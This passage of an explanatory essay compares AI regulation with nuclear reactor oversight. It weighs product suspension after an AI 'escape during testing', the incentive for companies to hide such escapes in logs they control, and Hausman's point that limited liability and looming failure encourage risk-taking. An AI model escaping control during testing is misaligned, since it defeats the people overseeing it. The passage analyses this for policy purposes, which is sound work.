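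A law could bring AI closer to the reactor model by letting a regulator suspend a company's existing products after a serious escape during testing. This would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. It would also give the company a much stronger reason to hide an escape, and the company controls the logs that would reveal it. Suspension would therefore work only if inspectors could read those logs without asking the company.

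Even then, the threat would depend on how much the company still had to lose. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay for damage beyond what the company is worth, so Hausman considers the profit motive too weak on its own to prevent a catastrophe. She also warns that the owner of a reactor about to close might skip repairs because it has few future profits left to protect. An AI company that is running out of money, or expects a rival to make its models worthless, would have a similar reason to take risks.
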